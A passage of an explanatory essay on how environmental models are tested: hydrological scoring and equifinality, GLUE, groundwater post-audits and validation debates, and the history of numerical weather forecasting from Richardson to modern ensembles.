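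Both sums run over all the time steps. A perfect simulation scores 1. One that does only as well as giving the average observed flow every day scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If the observed flows are 1, 2, 6 and 3 mm, their mean is 3 and the lower sum is 14. A model that gives 1, 3, 5 and 3 mm has an upper sum of 2, so its NSE is about 0.86. Because the formula squares the errors, a 2 mm error at a flood peak lowers the score as much as 1 mm errors on four ordinary days.

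Whether a score is good enough depends on the purpose and the river. Lane, Coxon and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking the predictive capability of hydrological models for river flow*, point out that a complex model with a score of 0.7 is doing badly if simple ones reach 0.9 in the same catchment. To provide a basis for such comparisons, they ran four storage models on 1,013 British catchments, each with 10,000 parameter sets. The models divide the soil into stores differently and use different formulas for runoff, yet each scored above 0.5 in at least 80% of the catchments, and overall they did about equally well. They did poorly in central Scotland and south-eastern England, often in catchments where the measured water going in and coming out did not balance.

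Because the models' scores are so close, hydrologists often choose one for other reasons. *Equifinality and Flux Mapping* (Khatami, Peel and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey by Addor and Melsen, who could usually predict which model a study used from where its first author worked. The model's suitability for the task was a less clear predictor.

### Two models with the same past and different futures

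Suppose two hydrologists model the same catchment with two linear stores. In both models, all the effective rain enters an upper store, which drains into a lower store, which drains into the river. In model A, the upper store has a time constant of 2 hours and the lower one 10 hours, so the soil passes water on quickly and the ground beneath releases it slowly. Model B swaps the two constants, so the soil drains slowly and the ground beneath drains quickly.

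After a short burst of 1 mm of effective rain, the outflow t hours later is the same in both models:

u(t) = (e^(−t/10) − e^(−t/2)) / 8 mm per hour

Each store delays and smooths the water that passes through it, and with two linear stores, the order does not affect the outflow. The models therefore have the same unit hydrograph and predict the same flow for every storm, so their Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is the same on any flow record.

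Now suppose that someone paves part of the catchment, and that this halves the time constant of the upper store.

| After 10 mm of effective rain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak flow before paving | 0.67 mm/h, at 4.0 h | 0.67 mm/h, at 4.0 h |
| Water in the upper store at that peak | 1.3 mm | 6.7 mm |
| Water in both stores at that peak | 8.0 mm | 8.0 mm |
| Peak flow after paving | 0.77 mm/h (up 16%), at 2.6 h | 1.09 mm/h (up 62%), at 3.1 h |

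In model A the slow lower store still spreads the water out, so paving has a modest effect, whereas in model B paving speeds up the slow store itself. The two hydrologists could have made the same correct flow forecasts for decades, yet they explain the flows differently and give the town different advice. On Woodward's account, at least one of their explanations must be wrong, because they answer the same what-if question differently. The hydrologists agree that paving makes the peak earlier and higher, so that part of the answer is robust in Bokulich's sense, at least across these two models.

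They could settle the dispute by measuring the water in the upper store during a storm, since model B has about five times as much there at the peak as model A. Measuring all the water in the catchment would not help, because both models have taken in the same rain and released the same flow, so they must hold the same total.

Khatami and colleagues report that Ebel and Loague ran a detailed model of an experimental catchment under five different assumptions about matters such as how wet the soil was at the start. All five runs matched the river flow reasonably well, with scores from 0.66 to 0.82. But when Ebel and Loague compared the modelled water pressure in the ground with measurements at three locations, four of the runs scored below zero. The fifth had scored 0.76 for river flow, so choosing the run with the best flow score would have meant choosing one that matched the pressure measurements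 poorly.

Measurements inside a catchment do not always help this much. A model may compute the average moisture of a block of soil several metres wide, while a probe measures only the soil within a few tens of centimetres. A mismatch may therefore come from one odd patch of soil rather than a fault in the model. *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005) reports that in several studies of rainfall and runoff, measurements from many points did disappointingly little to narrow down the choice of model.

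### The equifinality thesis

Beven uses the word equifinality for the situation in which many different models or parameter sets fit the available data about equally well. He took the word from the study of landforms, where similar hills or valleys may have quite different histories. The two-store example is extreme because the scores are exactly equal. Usually they differ slightly, but errors in the data could account for the difference.

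Beven argues in his manifesto that modellers should expect equifinality and account for it in their predictions. One reason is that a single flow record contains too little information to fix a dozen parameters, let alone a thousand. Another is that errors compensate for each other. For example, models often give too little flow when rain returns after a long dry spell. A modeller can correct this by assuming that the gauges missed some of the rain. The extra water may then leave the model's soil too wet, which the modeller can correct by reducing the rain in later storms. Each correction improves the simulated flow, whether or not the gauges were wrong.

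Hydrologists at the University of Arizona had also found many parameter sets with similar scores, and responded by developing better ways to search for the best one. Beven objects that the best set often changes with a different period of data or a different scoring method. Keeping only the best set also discards many that did almost as well and might give different predictions.

Beven knows that this troubles scientists who expect research to converge on one correct description. In *Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment*, he insists that his models are meant to represent real water, and he treats equifinality as a limit on what people can decide from the data they have. A new kind of measurement may rule out some of the surviving models. If it rules out all of them, he thinks hydrologists learn even more, because they have to look for a fault in the models or the data.

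### Predicting with every acceptable model

In *The future of distributed models*, Beven and Binley (1992) turned this view into a four-step procedure called Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE).

1. Choose one or more models and a plausible range for each parameter, then draw many parameter sets at random. For the two stores, one might draw both time constants from between 1 and 20 hours.
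2. Run the model with each set on the same past rainfall, and score the result against the measured flow, for example with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency.
3. Reject all the sets that score below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is strict, two groups of sets survive in the example, one close to model A and one close to model B.
4. Predict with all the surviving sets, give more weight to those with higher scores, and report the range of results.

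If the catchment is unchanged, the two groups agree and the range of predictions is narrow. For the paved catchment, they give peaks of about 0.77 and 1.09 mm per hour, and the flow record is not enough to decide between them. A hydrologist who had calibrated only a single best model would have reported one of these numbers without knowing about the other.

Searches of this kind are older than GLUE. In 1968 the geophysicist Frank Press randomly generated five million models of the Earth's interior and compared them with data such as the travel times of earthquake waves and the mass of the planet. The standard model of the time did not fit the data. Six of the random models did, but he dismissed three of them as implausible.

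Khatami and colleagues used the first three steps on 53 Australian catchments to see how much the surviving parameter sets differ. They ran SIMHYD with a million parameter sets for each catchment and kept those that scored close to the best they found. They then calculated, for each of these sets, how much of the flow had reached the river by each of three routes. Some water runs off because rain falls faster than the soil can absorb it. Some moves sideways through the soil or runs off saturated ground, and the rest seeps out of the groundwater.

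At Carmila Creek in Queensland, where the best score was just over 0.8, 287 sets came within 1% of it. Together they covered about a quarter of the possible mixtures of the three routes. When Khatami and colleagues accepted sets within 5% of the best, 69,090 qualified, and these covered nearly every possible mixture. At the Bremer River, one set within 5% of the best had almost 95% of the flow coming from the soil and saturated ground, while another had almost 80% coming from groundwater. A hydrologist who had found only one of the two might have confidently misidentified the river's main source of water.

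In other catchments, the versions of a model that fit well agree more about where the water comes from. At Dombakup Brook in Western Australia, 252 parameter sets for one model came within 5% of the best score, and in all of them most of the water came from groundwater. This agreement supports the groundwater explanation better than a single good fit would, although all 252 sets could share the model's mistakes.

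### Are the weights probabilities?

In statistics, the likelihood of a parameter set is the probability of the observed data if that set were correct. Computing it requires an assumption about the errors. If they are independent of each other and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a constant spread, the likelihood of each set at its best-fitting spread is proportional to

(error variance)^(−T/2)

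where T is the number of time steps. Take two parameter sets with Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies of 0.800 and 0.798. The error variance of the second is 1% larger. Over 1,000 days, the formula makes the first set about 145 times as likely as the second. GLUE with the efficiency as its weight treats the two as practically equal, and would still do so after 10,000 days with the same scores.

Many statisticians think this throws evidence away. They object that GLUE's weights are not true probabilities, so a range that contains 90% of the weight need not contain 90% of future flows. They also object that the modeller chooses the score and the threshold by judgement, and that ignoring the real pattern of the errors can bias the parameters. The dispute has lasted for decades. Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2012) restated their criticism in *Reply to comment by K. Beven et al*, and Beven and Binley (2014),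 in *GLUE*, still described the controversy as ongoing.

Beven replies that GLUE allows a formal likelihood wherever its assumptions are justified, but that in hydrology they seldom are. Statisticians developed formal likelihoods for cases where the model's form is right and the errors are random measurement noise. Much of the error in a river model is epistemic, meaning it comes from not knowing things such as how much rain fell between the gauges or how water moves under a hillside. Such errors vary with the weather and persist for days or weeks. A more elaborate formula for the errors may fit them, but may also hide a fault in the river model.

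Beven describes a GLUE study by Freer and colleagues in which the model got the start of the snowmelt wrong. For a long period afterwards, GLUE's predicted range followed the measured flow without containing it. Treating each of those days as independent evidence would have meant counting one mistake many times.

Beven's reply gives good reason to distrust the factor of 145, but it does not show that nearly equal weights are right or that GLUE's ranges are probabilities. He accepts that the ranges depend on the modeller's choices, but argues that these choices are at least stated openly, so others can criticise them. He has also proposed replacing the threshold with limits of acceptability, which are error margins around each observation that the modeller sets before running the model.

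Weighting the models differently does not help if they all leave out the same process. Beven gives the example of pesticides that bind strongly to soil. The standard equation for substances carried by water through soil predicts that these pesticides stay near the surface, and samples from different depths seemed to confirm it. But researchers found the pesticides in field drains, streams and groundwater. During storms, some water had rushed down through large pores and carried small amounts of pesticide with it. The equation uses a single average speed for the water, and hardly anyone had sampled often enough during storms to detect the faster flow. Scientists at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, had already described this kind of flow in 1882.

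## Groundwater: predictions checked years later

Below a certain depth, water fills all the pores and cracks in the ground. An aquifer is a layer of sand, gravel or rock that holds this water and lets it flow to a well. The water often moves only a few metres a year, so a leak or a new group of wells may take decades to show its full effect. Farmers and towns want to know how far the water level will fall if they keep pumping. Before burying radioactive waste, as the United States planned to do at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a government needs to know whether groundwater could carry it away over thousands of years. People usually have to act on a groundwater forecast long before anyone can check it, while weather forecasters can check theirs every day.

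Hydrologists cannot see a whole aquifer, so they rely on boreholes, often far apart, each of which shows the layers and the water level at one point. From these they form a conceptual model of which layers carry water and where it enters and leaves. They then divide the aquifer into cells and compute the flow with Darcy's law, in which flow is proportional to the slope of the water level and to the ground's conductivity, or how easily water passes through it. Because they know the water levels much better than the conductivity, they usually set the conductivity by calibration, adjusting it until the computed levels match the measured ones. More boreholes help only up to a point, because drilling enough to measure every cell could change the flow itself, and knowing the ground perfectly would require digging it all up.

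### Why nobody can prove a groundwater model true

That last point comes from *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994). At the time, American regulators wanted assurance that the models used in decisions about waste were trustworthy, and modellers often called their models "verified" or "validated". The US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and colleagues argue that no one can determine this.

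Their first premise is that verifying a model means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result. Arithmetic is closed in this sense. Their example of an open system is an author who says she will stay at home and revise her paper if it rains. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement described her plans honestly but did not cover everything that could affect them.

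They add that a model of a natural system is never closed. In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes later distinguished three ways models are open. The modeller may have left out something that matters, the equations may fit nature only roughly, and the numbers fed into them may be wrong. Adding processes does not close a model, because each one brings new parameters that the modeller has to estimate. As a model becomes more realistic, it becomes harder to tell whether a test of it means anything, which Oreskes calls the complexity paradox.

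The next premise is that different models can give the same results, the problem that Beven calls equifinality. Take an aquifer 20 m thick that drains into a river. Rain feeds it evenly, and no water crosses a line 2 km from the river. Along that line, the water level stands above the river by

height = RL² / (2Kb)

where R is the amount of rain that reaches the aquifer each year, L is the distance to the river, K is the conductivity and b is the thickness. If R is 0.2 m per year and K is 5 m per day, the height is 11 m. Halving both R and K also gives 11 m, and the two models agree about the level in every other well. But the water moves half as fast in the second model. If pores make up a quarter of the aquifer, a leak 1 km from the river reaches it after about 17 years in the first model and 35 years in the second.

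As with the two-store models of a catchment, another kind of measurement would let people choose between these two models, because the first releases twice as much groundwater into the river as the second. This is an exception to the claim by Oreskes and colleagues that when two models give the same results, people can choose between them only on grounds such as simplicity or personal preference.

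The last premise concerns logic. Concluding that a model is right because the wells show the levels it predicted is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If an author stays home to revise her paper whenever it rains, finding her there revising does not prove that it is raining, because she may also stay in on a sunny day.

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that a match between a model and observations only partly confirms the model. More matches, and more varied ones, make it more probable that the model is sound, but never certain. They therefore value models mainly as heuristics, meaning guides to further research. A model can strengthen a hypothesis that already has some support, expose problems in other models, or answer what-if questions that show which measurements are most needed.

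Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, had already reached a similar view from their experience with aquifers in South Dakota, New Mexico and California. They treated a groundwater model as a scientific hypothesis that tests can invalidate but never prove, and they wanted hydrologists to stop using the words "validation" and "verification". Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, explained that the public takes a "validated" model to be a correct one, whatever caveats the modellers add.

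The French hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues disagreed. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) summarises their view that validation cannot ensure perfection but helps hydrologists do their best by giving them more confidence in a model. They said that they did not want certainty and would settle for "engineering confidence". Oreskes and colleagues praise this as honest, but expect the public to react very differently to it than to a claim that a model is "verified".

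The 1994 argument rules out proof for every scientific hypothesis, not only for groundwater models, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers cannot verify the law of gravity either, yet they rely on it with good reason. How far to trust a groundwater model therefore also depends on how well such models have predicted in the past.

### Old forecasts compared with what happened

In a post-audit, hydrologists compare an old forecast with what happened. Oreskes and colleagues cite five post-audits from a 1992 review, and none found that the forecast had been accurate.

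A wrong forecast does not by itself show which part of the model was wrong. Oreskes gives the example of Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should seem to shift during the year. Sixteenth-century astronomers looked for this shift and did not find it, so many rejected the theory. The theory was right about the Earth's motion, but the astronomers had wrongly assumed that the stars were close enough for their instruments to detect the shift.

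Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, compared a forecast of water-level changes in central Arizona with measurements from 77 wells. Anderson, a hydrologist, had calibrated a model with about 40 years of data, from 1923 to 1964, and used it to forecast the changes from 1965 to 1974. On average, the forecast decline was 73 feet (22 m) too large, and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 m). Even after subtracting the average error, the forecasts for many wells would still have been off by 10 m or more.

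Anderson also had to assume how much water people would pump, and this assumption was far off. It can account for the average error in the forecast water levels. But the forecast was not most wrong where the assumed pumping was most wrong, so Konikow suspects that the model had other faults. It treated a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional, and it ignored land subsidence. Pumping compacts layers of clay, which makes the land sink and squeezes water out of the clay, and this water slows the fall of levels in the wells.

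A forecast can also be nearly right because its errors cancel, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) describes in *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources*. In 1965 a model of the heavily irrigated Blue River Basin in Nebraska forecast how far water levels would fall by 1982. The measured declines were roughly as large as forecast, though their pattern was more complicated. But farmers had pumped far more water than the model assumed, and with the true amount it would have forecast much larger declines than those measured. The model apparently underestimated how much water the aquifer released for each metre of decline, and it underestimated how much of the pumped water came from other sources, such as streams.

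Comparing only forecast and measured levels would have made the Nebraska model look good and the Arizona model look bad. Post-auditors learn more by rerunning the old model with the pumping that actually took place. The rerun tests how well the model predicts the aquifer's response to pumping, which someone must also understand to explain why the levels fell.

According to USGS, modellers in Nebraska had calibrated the model when there was still little pumping. Post-audits often find that the calibration period was too short or had too little pumping. A process that hardly matters under light pumping, such as water being drawn from a stream, can become important under heavy pumping, and there is little sign of it in the early data.

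In other cases, the basic picture of the aquifer is wrong. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* describes a model that predicted leakage from the aquifer above would replace 98 to 99% of the water pumped from the Sundre aquifer. The study found leakage supplied only 33%. Another 35 to 53% flowed in sideways through the Sundre aquifer itself, and the rest came out of storage or from the bedrock. From 1976 to 1998, levels in the observation wells fell by more than 44 feet (13 m) on average.

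Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, defines a surprise as new data showing that the basic picture behind a model is wrong. From the limited data he had, he estimates that this happens in 20 to 30% of model analyses. The true rate could be lower, because people may be more likely to re-examine models that have gone wrong, or higher, because a wrong picture that nobody has tested does not count as a surprise. The only remedy he knows is to collect as many kinds of data as possible and be ready to change the picture.

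Some forecasts do succeed. The summit crater of Kīlauea, a volcano in Hawaii, collapsed in 2018. A pond appeared at the bottom in July 2019 and grew into a lake, which lava boiled away in December 2020. *Post audit of simulated groundwater flow to a short-lived (2019-2020) crater lake* (Flinders, Kauahikaua and colleagues, 2021) reports that simple groundwater models correctly forecast when the lake would form and how fast it would fill. According to *Modeling groundwater inflow to the new crater lake at Kīlauea Volcano, Hawaiʻi* (Ingebritsen, Flinders and colleagues, 2021), the team took the conductivity of the rock and the height of the water table from a nearby borehole and geophysical surveys. They did not adjust these values to fit the lake, which makes the success more convincing than a calibrated fit would be. The forecast was also easier than the one in Arizona, because it covered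 a much shorter time and did not depend on how much water people would pump. Ingebritsen and colleagues warn that longer forecasts would be less reliable, partly because nobody knew how fast the hot lake was evaporating.

A Danish post-audit had a more mixed result. Engineers building a motorway at Silkeborg had to lower the groundwater by pumping, and a model had forecast how much they would need to pump. *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions* reports that the forecast was close, but that the original model had underestimated the uncertainty. The study's parameter tables also show how little calibration can reveal about some parts of the ground. In one version of the model, the 95% confidence range for the conductivity of the glacial clay runs from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 7 × 10⁸ metres per second. The upper limit exceeds the speed of light, so the range shows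 only that the data contained almost no information about this parameter. The pumping forecast probably did not depend much on the clay's conductivity, but other forecasts might.

### Adequate for what?

Many modellers still use the word validation, but no longer use it to mean proof. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues that people should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A model may pass that test despite known faults, or fail it even though it fits the data closely. Adequacy also depends on who will use the model and how.

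Both models of the aquifer beside the river are adequate for estimating the water level in a new well, as long as rainfall and pumping stay the same. At most one is adequate for estimating when a leak will reach the river, and a modeller cannot tell which from the wells. Calling both models "validated" without naming a purpose would hide this difference.

A group working on methods for testing models of nuclear waste sites had proposed an early version of this idea, that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues had already objected that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. But their objection is to a badly chosen purpose, and naming the purpose at least lets critics challenge it.

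On Parker's view, anyone who wants to use a model for conditions nobody has observed, such as a pumping rate ten times higher than any on record, has to argue that the same processes will still control the water level. The view provides no evidence that they will, and a good fit under light pumping supports the argument only weakly, as the Nebraska case shows.

### Testing on unfamiliar conditions

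The hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed some harder tests in 1986. All of them calibrate a model on one set of data and test it on another, but they vary in how different the two sets are.

| Test | Calibrate on | Test on | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | Part of a catchment's record | The rest of the record | The same catchment under similar conditions |
| Proxy-basin | One catchment | A similar catchment | A catchment without a gauge |
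| Differential split-sample | Dry years, for example | Wet years | The same catchment in a wetter climate |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Dry years in one catchment | Wet years in another | A catchment without a gauge, in a wetter climate |

According to Beven and Lane (2022), in *On (in)validating environmental models. 1. Principles for formulating a Turing-like Test*, few published studies have gone beyond the first row. Even that test is easy to spoil. Oreskes and colleagues point out that the model usually does badly on the second part of the record, and modellers then adjust it until it fits. The second part then becomes more calibration data, so no independent test remains.

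The differential test comes closest to testing a model under new conditions, because wet years are new to a model calibrated only on dry ones. If the model fails, there is good reason to distrust its forecasts for a wetter climate. If it passes, it has handled a change as large as the difference between the two sets of years, but that does not support a forecast for a climate wetter than any on record, or for another kind of change, such as paving the catchment. The test also needs a record with contrasting periods. In Nebraska in 1965, water levels had fallen significantly only in the north of the basin, so there was little heavy pumping to test the model on. A later post-audit can test the model under new conditions, if conditions have changed by then.

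Beven and Lane describe a blind test of SHE, a physically based grid model. The testers set the requirements before running the model and treated the catchment as if it had no gauge, so nobody could calibrate the model. SHE did not meet all the requirements, but hydrologists have continued to use it widely. Beven and Lane ask whether such a failure counts against the model as a whole or only against the way it was applied to that catchment.

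### Limits set before the model is run

Beven and Lane want to replace validation with invalidation, a serious attempt to find reasons to reject a model. They adapt Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine could count as intelligent if a questioner could not tell its answers from a person's. In the strict version for environmental models, experts would try to tell a simulation from real observations. In Beven and Lane's looser version, a model passes if relevant experts are convinced that it represents the system well enough for a stated purpose. The people involved should agree beforehand on what counts as good enough, allow for errors in the data, accept that every model may fail, and record their reasons so that others can check them.

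The main tool is the limits of acceptability that Beven had proposed in place of GLUE's threshold. Beven, Lane and colleagues (2022), in *On (in)validating environmental models. 2. Implementation of a Turing-like Test*, tried them on the River Kent in north-west England. They wanted a model that could predict how measures such as planting trees and storing water on floodplains would change flood peaks. For each storm, they calculated what share of the rain had reached the river in earlier storms with similar rainfall and similar flow beforehand. These shares varied widely, and some exceeded 100%, probably because of errors in the measured rain or flow. They set the limits for each storm from this spread and also allowed timing errors of up to two hours. Then they ran a storage-type model called Dynamic Topmodel with 100,000 parameter sets.

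| Requirement | Runs that met it |
|---|---|
| Within the limits at every time step | 0 |
| Within the limits at 99% of time steps | 0 |
| Within the limits at 95% of time steps | 1 |
| Within the limits at 90% of time steps | 498 |
| Within the limits at the 26 highest peaks | 3,249 |
| Within the limits at all 40 peaks | 0 |

Some of the runs had Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies above 0.9, high enough for many hydrologists to have accepted them, but the runs with the highest efficiencies were not among the 3,249 that reproduced the 26 highest peaks. Allowing a run to miss 10% of the time steps is also risky, because the missed steps may include the flood. Some of the 498 runs greatly overestimated the highest peaks.

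Beven and colleagues then tried the 3,249 runs on floods in the same river in 2005 and 2009. All of them reproduced the largest peak in both periods. More runs failed as the team added smaller peaks, and none remained after 11 peaks in 2005 and 15 in 2009. The team concludes that the model fails as a general account of the river's flow but may be good enough for predicting large floods, a decision it admits is subjective. The team fixed the limits in advance but seems to have settled on 26 of the 40 peaks after seeing the results, which weakens the test somewhat.

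A model can also fail its limits of acceptability more clearly. In *On hypothesis testing in hydrology*, Beven describes an application of SWAT, a widely used model, to flow and phosphorus in a small stream in Cumbria. To keep the best 1,001 of five million runs, the modellers would have had to make the limits 5.3 times wider than the errors in the data justified. Beven considers the model invalidated for that stream.

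The procedure depends on experts who are willing to reject models. Beven and Lane mention a comparison of 21 models in northern Scandinavia, in which the models' results differed greatly. The 26 researchers involved rejected one model because it did not conserve water, and kept the other 20. Beven and Lane suspect that loyalty to colleagues played a part. Part of their answer is to involve other people. In the Yorkshire town of Pickering, two scientists worked with residents who had been flooded, and the residents questioned assumptions that the modellers and the government agency had taken for granted. This led to a new plan for reducing floods.

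A model that survives such a test has not yet conflicted with the observations by more than their errors allow. For the Kent, this supports forecasts of large floods in the catchment as it is now. It gives much weaker support to forecasts of what new woodland would do, because river flow alone does not show whether the model produces the flow in the right way. Beven and colleagues suggest comparing the surviving runs with maps of where the water spread, which could eliminate more of them. Even then, no run would have been tested against data from a catchment with the new trees in it.

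When nobody can test the conditions in advance, people can still keep testing after the decision. A federal agreement requires a five-year post-audit of the groundwater model for the site of Faultless, an underground nuclear test in Nevada. Desert Research Institute (2006) reports that the period began in 2005 with the drilling of three new wells. Five years of good agreement with the model would be weak evidence about contamination that might take centuries to travel, but measurements from the wells could show much sooner that the basic picture of the aquifer is wrong.

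## Weather forecasting: useful predictions from approximate equations

In the early twentieth century, weather forecasters relied mostly on experience. They mapped the day's pressure readings, looked up similar maps from the past and expected the weather to develop as it had then. The Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes thought forecasters could calculate the weather instead. As Lynch recounts in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (2007), Bjerknes listed seven quantities that describe the air (pressure, temperature, density, humidity and three components of wind) and seven physical equations that link them. In principle, anyone who knew today's values could calculate tomorrow's, but Bjerknes saw no practical way to solve the equations.

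### Richardson's forecast

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to solve the equations by arithmetic. He divided the air over central Europe into cells about 200 km wide and five layers deep, and used the values in each cell and its neighbours to compute how fast conditions there were changing. He used observations from the morning of 20 May 1910, so he could compare his answer with what had happened. The forecast contained only 20 numbers for two points, but it took him about two years. He worked on it with a slide rule in France during the First World War, between trips as an ambulance driver.

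Richardson published the result in 1922. Surface pressure is normally about 1,000 hPa. He calculated that it should have risen by 145 hPa in six hours at a point in Bavaria, but the measured pressure had hardly changed.

Pressure at the ground comes from the weight of the air above, so it rises when more air flows into a column than out. The flows are large but nearly cancel, because air that enters from one side mostly leaves by another, and inflow at low levels tends to go with outflow higher up. Peter Lynch, an Irish meteorologist, estimates in *Richardson's forecast* that the pressure typically changes by about 0.4 hPa per hour, roughly a hundredth of the change the flows would produce separately. A 10% error in one measured wind can upset the cancellation and produce a computed change of about 36 hPa per hour. Richardson computed a change equivalent to 24 hPa per hour. In his data, air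 was flowing into the column in all five layers at once.

Richardson blamed the measured winds and suggested smoothing them. Lynch agrees that they were at fault, but thinks that removing the false inflow would not have been enough. On a large scale, the force that pushes air towards low pressure nearly balances the sideways deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. If the starting winds and pressures do not fit this balance, the air in the model oscillates in fast gravity waves, which resemble waves on water. Richardson took the rate of change at one moment and extended it over six hours, so he treated a brief change caused by these waves as if it would continue for the whole period.

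Lynch checked this diagnosis by repeating the forecast on a computer. With Richardson's grid, data and main equations, he got a change of 145.4 hPa. According to a review in American Scientist, reproducing the wrong answer gives some reassurance that the calculation contains no other mistake. Lynch then changed only the starting data. He ran the model briefly forward and backward from the starting time, and replaced each starting value with a weighted average of the values it took along the way. This averaging cancels fast oscillations but keeps slow changes. In *The Dolph–Chebyshev Window* (1997), Lynch reports that one version of this filter reduced the six-hour pressure change to −0.9 hPa and another reduced it to −2.3 hPa.

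Both results are close to the steady pressure that the barometer recorded, so the explanation does not depend on the choice of filter. The rerun shows why Richardson's forecast failed, but it does not show that his method could have predicted a storm, because a guess of "no change" would have been just as accurate on that calm day.

### Why simpler equations worked better

In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann set up a project in Princeton to forecast the weather by electronic computer, and he later persuaded the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead it. They first planned to use equations like Richardson's. But a computation becomes unstable if the fastest wave can cross more than about one grid cell in a time step, and gravity waves travel at about 300 metres per second. Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950), in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, calculated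 that they would need steps of 15 minutes or less. A one-day forecast would therefore take nearly 100 steps, a very large number for ENIAC, the computer they could borrow. They also expected the fast waves to obscure the slow motion they wanted to study, which would make the results very hard to interpret.

Charney therefore removed the fast waves from the equations. He estimated the size of each term for weather systems thousands of kilometres across and kept only the terms that mattered at that scale. In the simplest version, the atmosphere is a single layer that obeys one equation:

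d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

Here ζ is the spin of the air relative to the ground, and f is the spin it has because the Earth turns, which increases from the equator to the poles. Under the equation, their sum stays the same for each parcel of air as it moves. At 45° north, f is about 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ per second, and at 55° it is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁴. Air that leaves 45° with ζ = 0 therefore has a ζ of −0.16 × 10⁻⁴ when it reaches 55°. The negative value means the air turns clockwise, which takes it back south, and further south it starts to turn anticlockwise. This produces large, slow waves in the winds several kilometres up, which steer much of the weather below.

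The forecast needed only a map of the height at which the pressure is 500 hPa, about halfway up through the mass of the atmosphere. The computer derived the winds from this map by assuming they were in balance with the pressure, so a bad wind measurement could not spoil the forecast as it had spoilt Richardson's. Even an error in the map could not set off fast waves, because the equation does not allow them. Time steps of up to three hours gave almost the same forecasts as steps of one hour.

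In 1950 the team spent 33 days and nights at ENIAC and produced four one-day forecasts, each taking about a day to compute. Charney and his colleagues called one of them "uniformly poor". The others reproduced many of the large changes over North America and Europe. In *The ENIAC Forecasts* (2008), Lynch reports repeating all four with a later reconstruction of the weather of 1949. Only one clearly beat a forecast of no change when judged by the average size of the error. Three did so on a score based on how steeply pressure varies from place to place, which matters more for the wind. This modest success surprised most meteorologists, who had thought the equation too crude to forecast anything.

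Leaving out the fast waves helped because they contribute little to tomorrow's weather but magnify errors in the starting data and force the computer to take short time steps. Strevens, who is concerned with explanation, would say that a model can omit such waves because they make almost no difference to the outcome. Here the omission also improved the prediction.

The single-level equation leaves out how storms draw energy from temperature contrasts between air masses. Models with two or three levels can include this, but in the 1950s their forecasts were consistently worse, and American forecasters went back to a single level. According to *Before 1955*, a history of early weather and climate models, computer forecasts became more accurate than human ones only after well over a decade of routine use.

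Charney knew that his simplification would eventually have to be replaced, because it described smaller weather systems poorly. By 1966 meteorologists had faster computers and methods for balancing the starting data, and the German and American weather services introduced models based on fuller equations much like Richardson's. Forecasts in the United States improved immediately.

### How forecasters compute the weather now

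A weather service typically starts a forecast by waiting a few hours for observations to arrive from around the world, according to a textbook on LibreTexts. It rejects readings that look faulty, then merges the rest with its previous forecast, a step called data assimilation. The previous forecast fills large gaps in the observations and contains information from earlier ones.

Suppose the previous forecast gives a temperature of 12 °C for a place, with a typical error of 1 °C, and an instrument there reads 15 °C. The typical error of the reading is 2 °C, partly because one spot may not represent the whole model cell. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each value by one over the square of its error:

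(12 × 1 + 15 × ¼) / (1 + ¼) = 12.6 °C

The typical error of this estimate is about 0.9 °C, smaller than that of either value alone. Weather services make such estimates for millions of values at once, and have to keep winds and pressures in balance so that Richardson's problem does not return. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) merges observations from a window of several hours, in effect looking for a starting state from which the model would pass close to all of them.

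The model then advances this state in short steps. In 2006 the ECMWF model had cells about 25 km wide and 91 levels, so a single moment of weather took about 300 million numbers. By 2019 the cells were 9 km wide. That is still too wide for most individual clouds, so modellers use parameterisations, which are formulas that stand in for processes too small for the grid. One simple formula estimates cloud cover from relative humidity, H, which is the amount of water vapour in the air as a fraction of the most it can hold:

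cloudy share of the cell = 1 − √((1 − H) / (1 − H₀))

The parameter H₀ is the humidity at which the first clouds appear. If H₀ is 0.8 and the average humidity of a cell is 0.95, the formula makes half of the cell cloudy. Without the formula, the cell would have no cloud until its average humidity reached 1. Beven's unevenly absorbent patch of ground posed the same problem. The formula is an idealisation, since two cells with the same average humidity may have quite different clouds, but it is still useful. Lynch notes that British forecasters produced their first useful forecasts of rain and snow with a 1972 model that introduced a sophisticated set of such formulas.

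Finally, forecasters run the model many times, as an ensemble, from starting conditions that differ by roughly as much as the errors in the starting data. ECMWF's 2006 ensemble had 51 runs on a coarser grid than the main forecast. If 41 of them show rain in a town, a forecaster might put the chance of rain at 80%. If the runs soon diverge, the forecaster knows that the weather that week is hard to predict.

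### Why forecasts run out after about two weeks

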